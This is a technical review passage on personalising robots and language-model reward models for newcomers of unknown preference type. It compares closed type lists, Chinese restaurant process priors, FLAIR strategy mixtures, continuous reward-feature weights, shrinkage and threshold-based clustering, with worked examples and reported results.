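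Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a follow-up with 30 people in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015). They compared the type-based robot with one whose actions the participants specified by hand. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when they worked with the type-based one. Teams with the type-based robot were also more efficient in trials where people found it hard to specify the robot's actions.

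### Averaging the types' reward functions

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a simpler method to act for a newcomer. They weight each type's reward function by her assignment probability for that type and add the results:

r′(s, a) = Σₖ P(type k | X) · rₖ(s, a)

The system then follows the best policy for the averaged reward function r′. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state times the reward for doing so. Averaging a policy's value over the types therefore gives the same result as computing its value once with r′. So the best policy for r′ has the highest expected value, given the current information about the newcomer.

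The calculation leaves out the value of what the system could learn by waiting. Suppose a robot must present one side of a box to a worker. Presenting the correct side earns 10 points and the wrong side loses 10, while waiting loses one point and reveals which side the worker wants. If the robot thinks one side has a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward for presenting that side is 2 points, so a robot using this calculation presents it immediately. A robot that plans for new information waits and expects 9 points.

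Nikolaidis and colleagues showed this kind of waiting in a task where the robot held a large box while a person refinished its two sides. The person first moved to the right, and the robot's probability for "right side first" rose, but the robot stayed still. When the person walked to the left, the robot moved the box to the left.

Both methods assume the newcomer comes from the same population as the earlier demonstrators. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues build this assumption into their problem definition, which has at most K reward functions, each represented at least once in the logs. Their weights also include each type's share of the logs, so these shares have to apply to the newcomer too.

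### Learning groups and rewards together

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* gives a practical reason to keep the list of types short. US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered exoskeletons intended for medical use. A manufacturer might manage this for five control policies but could hardly do it for a separate policy for each patient. The paper's system, PREC, therefore lets the manufacturer set K. This argument can hold even if people's tastes vary continuously and the types are only a simplification.

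The system's 30 users are simulated. Each one labels short clips of a simulated walking robot as good or bad, using its own weights on three qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. PREC first learns a shared description of movement from unlabelled data. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward function that best explains their labels and retraining each reward function on its members' labels. Other users' labels also count, at 5% of the normal weight, so that a reward function with few members does not depend on a handful of labels.

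The *silhouette score* measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one, with a maximum of 1. With 50 labels per user and two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and its best rivals 0.62. With five groups, it scored 0.54 and the best rival 0.27. Joint learning therefore helped more with five groups, where the system had to make finer distinctions.

The researchers then trained a control policy for each group and measured how well it satisfied the users. Users gave 50 labels each for two of the robots and 100 each for the other two. In tests without label errors, PREC with three or five groups satisfied users better than separate models for each user or one shared model, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The advantage largely remained after the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

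The result changed with more data: in tests on one robot with 500 labels per user, separate models gave the highest average satisfaction. The shared model did surprisingly well for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its performance fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels. All 30 users took part in training, so none of these tests included new users.

### Fixed groups in language-model rewards

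*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the number of groups in advance. It adds K reward functions, or heads, to an existing reward model and treats each recorded choice between two answers as coming from one of K hidden groups. A small router network estimates each group's weight from the prompt. The router then learns from 50 labelled examples per criterion how to adjust the weights when a user asks for a quality such as scientific rigour.

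On a dataset with nine such criteria, the system predicted 82% of choices correctly, compared with 66% for a single reward function. On a second dataset, the gain was only two percentage points. The heads learned opposing preferences. One was right in every comparison about clarity but in only 33% of those about creativity, while another was right in 28% and 90%, respectively. Too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm except that the router needed more labelled examples. However, these groups correspond to criteria for judging answers, and one person may use different criteria for different questions.

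Results for groups of real people are weaker. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 human annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices, compared with 52.1% for one shared model and 50% for chance. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) tried two to six preference groups and chose three, with a silhouette score of only 0.199. The low score suggests that the groups are poorly separated, since a system can always produce the requested number of groups even when they barely differ.

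### Confidence in the wrong type

The main objection to a closed list is that it assigns a type even to people who fit none, often with high confidence. The probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one type raises the probability of the others. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) explains that these probabilities measure only how likely the models are relative to one another, not whether any of them is correct. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives an example in which both listed types predict a player's moves only about half the time.

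More data can make the problem worse. For the driver who splits her trips equally between the two routes, each further pair of trips multiplies the odds of type B over type A by 1.8. In the long run, the system would stay undecided only about a driver who took the fast route on 58% of her trips.

The same problem appeared in the bookcase study. Nemlekar and colleagues trace part of their prediction errors to people who belonged to no group, and name four of the 18 as examples. Such errors can have more serious consequences in surveillance, which Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give as a motivation for their work. They describe a system that classifies people as "normal" or "threatening". It would have to put a person with an unusual but harmless purpose into one of these two categories.

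### Checking the fit and reopening the list

Planning under uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. It makes a robot cautious when two listed types are both plausible, but it gives the robot little reason to wait when the robot assigns 98.7% probability to the wrong type.

A better safeguard is to test whether the chosen type fits at all. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, simulate actions from the assumed type and compare their scores with the scores of the person's real actions. The system rejects the type if a difference as large as the one observed would be improbable for a true member of that type. The method also works when the type's action probabilities change from step to step, where a simple count of actions would mislead.

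In the route example, a count is enough. The table is for a driver who divides her trips equally, when 80 earlier drivers were type A and 19 were type B. The third column gives the chance that a true type B driver would take the fast route at least as often as she does.

| Trips | Closed list: probability of type B | Chance of such behaviour under type B | Open list, α = 1: probability of a new type |
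|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 18% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 81% | 3.3% | 13% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 0.3% | 55% |

With the closed list, the probability of type B rises as the fit gets worse. At a 5% threshold, the test rejects neither known type after four trips but rejects both after ten, well before a new type becomes the most probable on the open list. The test may also wrongly reject up to one true member in twenty at this threshold, and more if the system repeats it after every trip.

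Rejecting all the known types leaves the newcomer's preferences unknown. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest constructing another hypothesis or using a default plan, such as the action with the best worst-case result. If the options include the ring road, worth 7 to both known types, it would be the default. It is safe for types A and B but may not suit someone who belongs to neither.

The designer can also periodically revise the list of types by clustering newcomers together with the earlier demonstrators. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) notes that methods exist for revising the set of types when it describes a person poorly. *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (2025) connects users according to a similarity threshold and does not fix the number of groups. With a strict threshold, an unusual person can remain in a group of her own until similar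 people arrive. Until the next round of clustering, however, she has to use the default plan or the reward function of a type that does not fit her. For a medical exoskeleton, the manufacturer would also have to validate the new type's control policy before she could use it.

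## Describing the newcomer by a mixture or by continuous coordinates

Both approaches described so far work poorly for the driver who divides her trips equally between the two routes. A closed list places her in type B with growing confidence, and the Chinese restaurant process rule needs 20 trips before it favours a new type. But she may not need a type at all. Type A drivers take the fast route nine times in ten and type B drivers two times in ten, so she falls between them.

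### People who differ by degree

If tastes vary continuously, every newcomer is, strictly speaking, a new type. Her distance from people the system already knows is then more useful than whether she is new, and the designer chooses where to draw any line between "known" and "new". We would expect such a population to produce poorly separated preference groups like those in the previous section.

Tastes can also combine in many ways. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, simulated users who each like or dislike 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its share of adverbs. That allows 2¹³ = 8,192 types of user, most of which would have no members in a realistic log, but 13 numbers are enough to describe any of these users. A user with an unseen combination of tastes is a new type only in a weak sense, because earlier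 users have already shown each of those tastes separately.

The simplest description by degree is a blend of known types. A blend with weights of 43% on type A and 57% on type B predicts that the driver takes the fast route on half of her trips, which matches her habit. These weights describe the driver herself and stay the same as her evenly split trips accumulate, whereas assignment probabilities on a closed list keep shifting towards type B.

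A mixture can describe only habits that lie between the known types, so no mixture of A and B describes a driver who always takes the fast route.

### FLAIR: fit a mixture first, then consider a new strategy

*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) combines blending with the option of adding a new type. Its system, FLAIR, receives demonstrations one at a time and keeps a list of "strategies", each with its own reward function and its own *policy*, a rule for choosing actions. All strategies also share a reward function for the task itself, such as getting the ball back over the net.

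When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it with a mixture of the policies it has:

action = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_M a_M

Here aⱼ is the action that policy j would take, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, runs each mixture in a simulator and records which states it visits. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of states in the demonstration and in the mixture's run, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more.

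If the best mixture's divergence is below a threshold ε, FLAIR accepts the mixture and adds nothing to its list. Otherwise, it trains a new reward function and policy on the new demonstration alone and measures their divergence too. If this new strategy fits better than the mixture, FLAIR adds it to the list. If not, it keeps the mixture and leaves the list unchanged.

The formula averages actions. This works for table-tennis strokes, since a paddle angle halfway between those for a topspin and a slice still produces a stroke. It works badly for other choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. If one policy goes left and another goes right, their average drives into the obstacle.

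FLAIR still uses the demonstrations of people it describes by mixtures to train the strategies' reward functions. If a demonstration has weight w on a strategy, FLAIR trains that strategy's reward function to make the demonstration w times as probable as the one that founded the strategy. In an ablation, this step improved task performance by 70%.

Searching for weights also takes far fewer trial runs than training a new policy. In simulation, FLAIR needed 77% fewer to reach the same fit, and three of the ten newly trained policies never reached it within 10,000 runs.

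### How the threshold differs from the Chinese restaurant process rule

Unlike the Chinese restaurant process rule, FLAIR's test ignores how many members each known type has. A strategy used by one person counts as much as one used by ninety, and adding drivers to a known type does not make it harder for a newcomer to start a new strategy. This protects people with rare tastes, but it also leaves the system with nothing else to rely on when a demonstration is too short to be informative.

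When applied to a few route choices, the same test can add a new strategy for a driver who belongs to a known type. Suppose a newcomer takes the fast route on all of her first four trips. The best mixture is type A alone, which predicts the fast route 90% of the time and has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. A new strategy fitted to her trips predicts the fast route every time and has a divergence of zero, so the system adds it if the threshold is below 0.105. But a true type A driver has a 66% chance of starting with four fast trips. The Chinese restaurant process rule with α = 1 gives a new type a probability of only 0.4% in this case.

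FLAIR also trains the new strategy on the same demonstration it uses for the comparison. Like Choi and Kim's shortcut, it does not penalise the new strategy for its flexibility. The main safeguard is ε, which the designer must set high enough to allow for chance variation.

The number of strategies on the list also depends on the order in which drivers arrive. If drivers who take the fast route 90%, 20% and 50% of the time arrive in that order, the third is a mixture of the first two, and the list has two strategies. If the 50% driver arrives second, her strategy is added to the list, which ends up with three. The Chinese restaurant process does not depend on order in this way.

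Chen and colleagues warn that this dependence is more serious when the first demonstrations do not represent a diverse set of strategies. The shared task reward then becomes biased, and the early policies are too similar for mixtures of them to represent later users. They suggest training on representative demonstrations before deployment, or using strategies learned later to reinterpret earlier demonstrations. The first remedy requires the designer to know in advance roughly how people differ.

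### Simulated demonstrators and a table-tennis robot

To test how FLAIR's list of strategies grows, Chen and colleagues gave it 100 demonstrations in each of three simulated tasks. They built each set from five policies and 95 random mixtures of the five, so a perfect result would be five strategies.

| Task | Strategies after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 17 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 |
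| Walking on two legs | 6 |

FLAIR kept its list of strategies far shorter than the number of demonstrators, and its task performance held up as demonstrations accumulated, but in the pole task it created more than three times as many strategies as necessary. The test also favoured the method, because nearly all the simulated demonstrators really were mixtures. An earlier version of the system, described in *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022), found seven strategies in 100 demonstrations.

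The researchers also checked how well the divergence separates demonstrations that need a new strategy from those that a mixture can cover. In the pole task, the area under the curve was 0.92, so if we pick one demonstration of each kind at random, the one that needs a new strategy has the higher divergence 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless measure. The divergence is therefore a good indicator of novelty, at least when demonstrations are complete simulated runs, but the designer still has to choose the cut-off.

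The study with real people used a robot arm that plays table tennis. One person taught it four strokes (push, slice, topspin and lob) by moving the arm. Then 28 participants each demonstrated their preferred stroke five times. They watched the robot play with three policies, in random order, and rated how well each one performed the task and matched their preference.

| Policy | Task score | Preference score |
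|---|---|---|
| Best mixture of the four strokes | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Policy learned only from the participant's demonstrations | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Mixture chosen to fit as badly as possible | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The best mixture beat the individually trained policy on both the task and preference scores by statistically significant margins. Its advantage was larger on the task, which supports pooling, because the four strokes already worked while a policy trained on five demonstrations often did not. Participants gave the worst mixture a low preference score, which shows that they noticed the weights. The experiment did not include the decision to add a fifth stroke, so it is stronger evidence for mixing than for the threshold.

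### A vector of weights over shared features

Mixtures still need a list of strategies. Barreto and colleagues drop the list and describe each person by a short vector of weights. Their model computes d *reward features* for every answer y to a prompt x, and a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Everyone shares the features φ, but each person has their own weights w. A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature. The weights need not add up to one, so a newcomer can lie outside the range of earlier people, which a mixture does not allow.

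The system first learns the features φ and the earlier raters' weights together, from comparisons labelled with anonymous rater IDs. For a newcomer, it freezes the features and fits only her weights w. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that she prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on w · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)], so the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. Unlike the clustering methods in the earlier sections, it can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

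A single comparison constrains the weights very little. If a newcomer prefers an answer that is both longer and more formal, she may like length, or she may like formality enough to put up with the length. Barreto and colleagues measured how quickly more comparisons resolve such ambiguities. They trained a model on 60 simulated raters and tested it on 500 new users. The model never received the 13 true properties and used 32 learned features instead.

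| Comparisons from the new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, the model is only somewhat better than guessing. Most of the improvement comes by the tenth comparison, although the estimate for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction.

Giving a language model a user's comparisons in the prompt did not work as a substitute. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, received ten comparisons each and predicted the users' other choices about as accurately as random guessing.

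The features have to come from enough different people. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound stays above zero even if each rater supplies unlimited comparisons. With a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different randomly drawn rater. A company that wants to serve newcomers should therefore usually recruit more raters rather than collect more comparisons from the same ones.

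The researchers also varied the raters' tastes while keeping the new users' tastes the same. The mismatch hurt a single shared reward function much more than it hurt the personal weights. This makes sense because a feature remains useful when the proportion of people who like it changes, whereas an average of the raters' tastes does not.

Real people have been a harder test, and with little data per person, fitting personal weights can be worse than not personalising at all. *One Adapts to Any* by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) uses LoRe as a baseline, which Barreto and colleagues describe as having the same architecture as theirs. On new users in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, LoRe predicted 63.1% of choices correctly, compared with 64.2% for one reward function shared by everyone. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons, LoRe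 did slightly better than the shared function, at 68.6% against 67.8%.

### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues address this weakness with Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a good starting point for the weights. The system takes the starting weights w₀ and moves them a short way in the direction that best explains the newcomer's comparisons:

w = w₀ − η∇L(w₀)

L measures how badly the weights predict her choices, ∇L is its slope, and η sets the step size. During training, the system takes this step with a tenth of an earlier user's comparisons, tests the result on the remaining nine tenths, and adjusts w₀ and the shared features so that the step works better for the next user.

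With about three conversations from each new PRISM user, the method correctly predicted 64.9% of choices, compared with 64.2% for the shared reward function. On the Reddit data, with 50 comparisons per new user, it predicted 69.0%, compared with 67.8%. A newer underlying model raised the method's scores to 65.2% and 69.6%, but the shared function did not have the same improved inputs. The method's accuracy rose steadily with the number of comparisons, and its advantage over other personalised methods was clearest when there were very few.

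For a newcomer with three conversations, most of this success comes from the starting point, which the system learned from other people. When the researchers fitted each user's weights without it, accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, below that of the shared function.

Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to users whose choices the model predicts badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure may be this low largely because these users were selected for their low scores on short tests. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each test had nine comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 37% by chance alone.

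### A distribution for each person

A single vector looks equally definite after one comparison and after a hundred. Lee and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution, which has a centre and a width in each dimension. Their system, variational reward factorization, turns each comparison into a small normal distribution of its own and combines them:

centre = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

variance = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²)

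Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the centre and width for comparison i. Clear comparisons count for more than ambiguous ones, and the person's distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. The system then measures the distance from this distribution to each of several shared "preference bases", which are also normal distributions. Closer bases get more weight in the person's reward function.

For simulated users with very diverse tastes and nine comparisons each, the method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, while a shared reward function predicted 90.5%. For new PRISM users with about ten comparisons each, the figures were about 62% and 60%. Lee and colleagues also tested one, three, five, seven and nine comparisons on PRISM. Their method did best at every number, and its margin over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9%, with a single comparison.

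The more useful gain may be knowing how far to trust a prediction. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with the shared function to 2.7, but on the larger of two Reddit training sets it did not shrink. A system that can detect when its estimate is weak can act cautiously or ask the user a question.

### Changing the network as the comparisons arrive

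In September 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, proposed preference-aligned test-time training. It stores a newcomer's preferences in a small part of the reward model's own network. This part starts with shared weights W₀, and each comparison adds a correction:

W = W₀ + η Σ v(kᵢ⁺ − kᵢ⁻)ᵀ

The vectors kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and v is a direction in the network that corresponds to higher reward. A new answer gains reward if its representation is more similar to those of the answers she chose than to those of the answers she rejected. The system computes this correction directly, without further training for each person.

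The researchers developed the method after finding a fault in reward models that receive a user's comparisons as part of the prompt. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels to reverse the user's preference, these models kept their original prediction in 86% of cases. With test-time training, 78% of predictions changed as they should. The experiment used only small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger ones may use the labels better.

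All the accuracy tests used four comparisons per user. On simulated users who judge answers by either helpfulness or honesty, the smaller model predicted 75.4% of choices, compared with 69.6% for Meta Reward Modeling and 49.9% for a shared function. With four criteria, the scores were 64.0%, 59.4% and 58.4%, respectively.

We can learn little from these figures about people of an unknown type, because the test users had the same two or four criteria as the training users. A third dataset included 20 new simulated users, who supplied half of the test comparisons. Wang and colleagues' method scored 61.3% there, but that score covers both the new users and 100 familiar ones. The two-criterion test is an ideal case for a closed list of two types, but none of the paper's baselines applies Bayes' rule to such a list.

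### Shrinkage toward the population mean

Continuous methods avoid the choice between types, but they still need a default for someone with little data. Before the first comparison, Meta Reward Modeling uses w₀ and test-time training uses W₀, both learned from other people. After one or two comparisons, the estimate is usually still close to this starting point. Variational reward factorization pulls each person's distribution toward the region that the preference bases occupy. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell both when they removed this pull and when they made it too strong. They suggest that a strong pull can suppress what is individual about a user.

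Statisticians call this pull *shrinkage*, and the route example shows how it works. Suppose the system assumes that drivers' rates of taking the fast route follow a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the rates of the 99 earlier drivers. The mean is 77%, and the distribution has the same effect as 1.4 imaginary trips:

estimated rate = (1.4 × 0.77 + fast trips) / (1.4 + all trips)

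Before her first trip, a newcomer's estimated rate is 77%, which matches no driver's actual habit. After four trips, her own behaviour has 75% of the weight. The earlier drivers' mean has only the remaining 25% because their rates vary so much. If their rates had the same mean but a tenth of the variance, the system would add about 23 imaginary trips, and after four evenly split trips it would still estimate 73%.

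The next table compares this estimate with soft assignment under the Chinese restaurant process rule, with α = 1.

| Newcomer | Trips so far | True rate | Soft assignment to types | Shrinkage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits her trips evenly | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Splits her trips evenly | 20 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Type B, fast route on 1 trip in 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Type B, fast route on 1 trip in 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

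The continuous estimate is better for the driver who falls between types, and much better after 20 trips. Assigning a type is better for the driver who belongs to type B, because a handful of trips is enough to identify the type and the system then uses a rate learned from 19 people. The better approach overall depends on how many newcomers resemble each driver.

The defaults hardly differ. Before any trips, soft assignment predicts the fast route with probability 0.76, and the shrinkage estimate is 0.77. The 80 drivers of type A largely determine both numbers, so the majority still influences the prediction for a newcomer when the model doesn't use types.

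### What a system loses without types

A developer can inspect and test a type, as the exoskeleton manufacturer in the previous section needed to do. Lee and colleagues recover part of this advantage by labelling their preference bases. For each base, they gave a language model ten comparisons from the five nearest users, and it wrote a short description, such as "direct & structured". These labels help a developer understand a user's weights, but each user still has a different blend, and a blend's behaviour may not follow from that of its parts.

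The system also loses its explicit probability that the newcomer has a new reward type. In Lee and colleagues' method, the width of a person's distribution measures uncertainty about her, not the probability that she is a new type. The weights depend only on the differences between her squared distances to the bases. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, squared distances of 1 and 2 give weights of 73% and 27%, and so do squared distances of 101 and 102. A person far from every base can therefore get the same reward function as a person close to one, much as a closed list assigns a type to someone who fits none. A developer could flag such people by setting a threshold on the distances themselves, similar to FLAIR's threshold.

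With reward features, it can be hard to notice that a newcomer cares about something none of the features captures. This is because 32 weights can generally reproduce any 30 choices exactly, whatever the reasons for them. The developer can hold back some of the newcomer's comparisons and check whether the fitted weights predict them, but this leaves fewer comparisons for the fit.

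## Can a few demonstrations tell the types apart?

A newcomer's first trips identify her type only if their evidence outweighs the prior. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into a sum, which makes it easy to work out how many trips that takes:

ln(odds of B over A) = ln(prior odds of B over A) + Σ ln[P(xᵢ | B) / P(xᵢ | A)]

Here xᵢ is her i-th trip, and each term of the sum is a *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures the evidence from one trip in *nats*. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

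In the route example, the log holds 80 drivers of type A and 19 of type B, so the prior for a newcomer is 1.44 nats against type B. A scenic trip adds ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats, in favour of type B, and a fast trip adds ln(0.9/0.2), or 1.50 nats, against it. A type B driver takes the scenic route on four out of five trips, so her trips favour type B by an average of 1.36 nats each, and at that rate she cancels the prior in one or two trips.

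Now suppose that the 19 drivers took the fast route 70% of the time instead of 20%. The prior is the same, but each trip by a member of this type provides only 0.15 nats of evidence on average, so it takes nine or ten trips to cancel the prior. The result also depends more on chance. The table gives the probability that the system ranks a true member's own type above type A.

| Trips | Smaller type takes the fast route 20% of the time | Smaller type takes it 70% of the time |
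|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 47% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% |

A driver who takes the fast route 70% of the time takes longer to classify if nobody in the log drives as she does. With α = 1, the Chinese restaurant process rule starts with odds of 80 to 1 (4.4 nats) for type A over a new type, and the new type's flexibility also lowers its likelihood. If she takes the fast route on exactly seven trips in ten, a new type becomes more probable than type A after about 40 trips.

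A single demonstration can contain many choices, however. If a recorded drive has 40 decisions and each gives 0.15 nats, the drive gives 6 nats, which is enough to overcome either prior. Three long drives may therefore be enough to tell the types apart even when three route choices are not. The number of choices in a drive also helps to explain why FLAIR's divergence measure detected novelty so well from complete simulated runs.

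For users of language models, the first few comparisons bring most of the improvement in some studies. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a personalised reward model reached 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% accuracy with one, two, three and four comparisons per user. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) used language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, to imitate individual evaluators. One example per evaluator gave significantly worse results than four or eight, and four and eight did not differ significantly. But the simulated users of Barreto and colleagues, who had 13 separate tastes, needed about ten comparisons before predictions improved much. Also, at 72.5% accuracy, the model in *P-GenRM* still predicted more than one choice in four wrongly, so more examples of the same kind may add little even though the model does not yet capture the person's preferences well.

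### Choi and Kim's experiments

In 2012, Choi and Kim tested how well their method could separate demonstrators on two small simulated problems and a video game. Their loss is V*(r) − V^π(r), where r is a person's true reward function, V*(r) is the value of the best behaviour under r, and V^π(r) is the value under r of acting on the learned reward function. The loss is zero whenever the two behaviours are equally good under r, even if the system has assigned the person to the wrong type, so it measures how much value is lost through errors rather than how many errors the system makes.

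The first problem was a grid of 64 cells, divided into 16 regions. Choi and Kim drew three reward functions at random, each of which rewarded or penalised about three regions on average, and generated paths of 40 moves. With only a few paths per reward function, neither their method nor the one with a fixed number of clusters grouped the paths well. This is why pooling improved so little on separate fitting.

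The simulated highway was easier because its three drivers had very different styles. With three drives from each driver, or 120 decisions per driver, Choi and Kim's method grouped the drives almost perfectly. It also had the lowest loss on new drives, though none came from a new type of driver. The version with at most six clusters usually grouped the drives nearly as well, so its higher loss does not mean that a closed list cannot separate these drivers.

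The third test used the game *Mario Bros.* Four players with different styles supplied three runs each. Each number in the next table is the group to which a method assigned one run.

| Player | Open number of types | At most four types | At most eight types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: collects coins and kills enemies | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector: avoids killing enemies | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
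| Enemy killer: avoids coins | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Speedy player: avoids both | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

When the number of types was left open, the method grouped one of the coin collector's runs with the expert's and split the enemy killer's runs into two types. With a new user, the first error would assign a similar player's reward function, and the second would treat a known type of player as new. The expert and the coin collector were easy to confuse because the reward functions learned for them both led to about 21.6 coins per level and differed mainly in the number of enemies killed, 3.1 against 1.6. A coin collector who met few enemies would look much like an expert.

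The closed versions did worse, and neither put the enemy killer in a separate group, even though Choi and Kim restarted the search 100 times. They also wrote a program that displays the probability that a player belongs to each known type or to a new one. Assigning a new user requires the same choice between known and new types, but they gave no error rate for it.

### Two types recovered, three types confused

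In July 2026, Katupilla and Lakshminath revisited Choi and Kim's model in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. They ran their tests on ObjectWorld, a grid of 100 cells on which simulated demonstrators seek or avoid objects of certain colours. They used ten paths of 20 steps for each reward type. They scored the results by the *adjusted Rand index*, which compares the system's grouping with the true one. A perfect grouping scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

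With two types, one that liked red and disliked blue and one with the opposite tastes, the system scored 1.000. Adding a third type, which liked black and disliked green, lowered the score to 0.58. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the type that liked blue was only avoiding red. It could do that in 78% of the cells, and its paths overlapped with those of the type that liked black.

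The researchers then searched 20 random layouts and found one with red, blue and black objects. This layout scored 0.48 because the paths still overlapped. According to the paper, the system found the correct number of types in every run. But the paper also reports that, on this second layout, the system found three groups only temporarily and kept merging two of them.

Values of α from 5 to 15 did not raise the three-type score, because tripling α adds 1.1 nats to the log-odds of a new type but no evidence to distinguish two types with similar paths. A shortage of data doesn't explain the result either. Each type supplied 200 decisions, and 120 per driver were enough on Choi and Kim's highway, though the two problems differ in other ways.

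The study is small, with 20 or 30 paths in each test, and its results depend on how long the search runs. With two types and 300 rounds of search instead of 500, the score was only 0.458 for α values of 1, 3 and 5. At α = 7 it was 0.667, with four groups instead of two. Some poor groupings therefore come from an unfinished search rather than ambiguous demonstrations.

### How similar people must be before pooling helps

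Before a system can match newcomers to types, it has to decide whose data to combine. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Linear Bandits*, analysed this decision for logs of a fixed size. Their system estimates each user's reward weights separately and combines the data of users u and v only if

‖θ̂ᵤ − θ̂ᵥ‖ < γ̂ − margin

The left side is the distance between the two estimates. The designer chooses the threshold γ̂, and the margin is larger when either user has little data. Users with less than a minimum amount of data are not grouped with others. A newcomer with three trips would therefore get a reward function based only on those trips, whereas the Chinese restaurant process rule would rely heavily on the majority's trips.

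Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the reward that the system loses by serving a user imperfectly is at most

√(d/N) + η · γ̂

Here d is the number of reward weights, N is the amount of pooled data from people who share the user's preferences, and η is the fraction of pooled data from people who do not. The first term is noise, which shrinks as N grows, and the second is bias, which grows with η. Raising γ̂ reduces the noise but risks adding bias.

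The best threshold is γ, the smallest distance between any two groups. A higher threshold can admit users from other groups, and a lower one can exclude users who belong. The data each user must supply for reliable grouping grows in proportion to d/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data needed.

A designer who doesn't know γ can estimate it from the users whose preferences clearly differ from the newcomer's. The system computes a lower and an upper limit on each of these users' distance from the newcomer. A cautious policy sets γ̂ to the smallest lower limit, and a generous one sets it to the smallest upper limit. Liu and colleagues recommend the cautious policy for medical treatment, where data from the wrong patients could do harm, and the generous one when there are many weights to estimate. If no user clearly differs from the newcomer, the system doesn't pool anyone's data with the newcomer's.

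Their simulations had 1,000 users in ten groups. The table gives the average reward lost for two sizes of dataset.

| Method | 200,000 data points | 1,000,000 data points |
|---|---|---|
| One reward function for everyone | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Separate reward function for each user | 0.145 | 0.0076 |
| Pooling similar users, cautious threshold | 0.000037 | 0.000008 |

More data removed most of the noise from separate fitting but did not reduce the bias from pooling everyone. With less data (20,000 to 100,000 points), the threshold method lost at least 66% less than earlier methods on preferences derived from Yelp and MovieLens ratings.

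Grouping a new user with the wrong people can still be the better choice at first. For the driver who takes the fast route 70% of the time, an estimate based on her own trips has a typical error of 26 percentage points after three trips, 20 after five and 10 after 20. If the system treats her as a member of type A, the error is always 20 points. Type A therefore predicts her behaviour at least as well as her own record does for about the first five trips, after which the system should stop using it.

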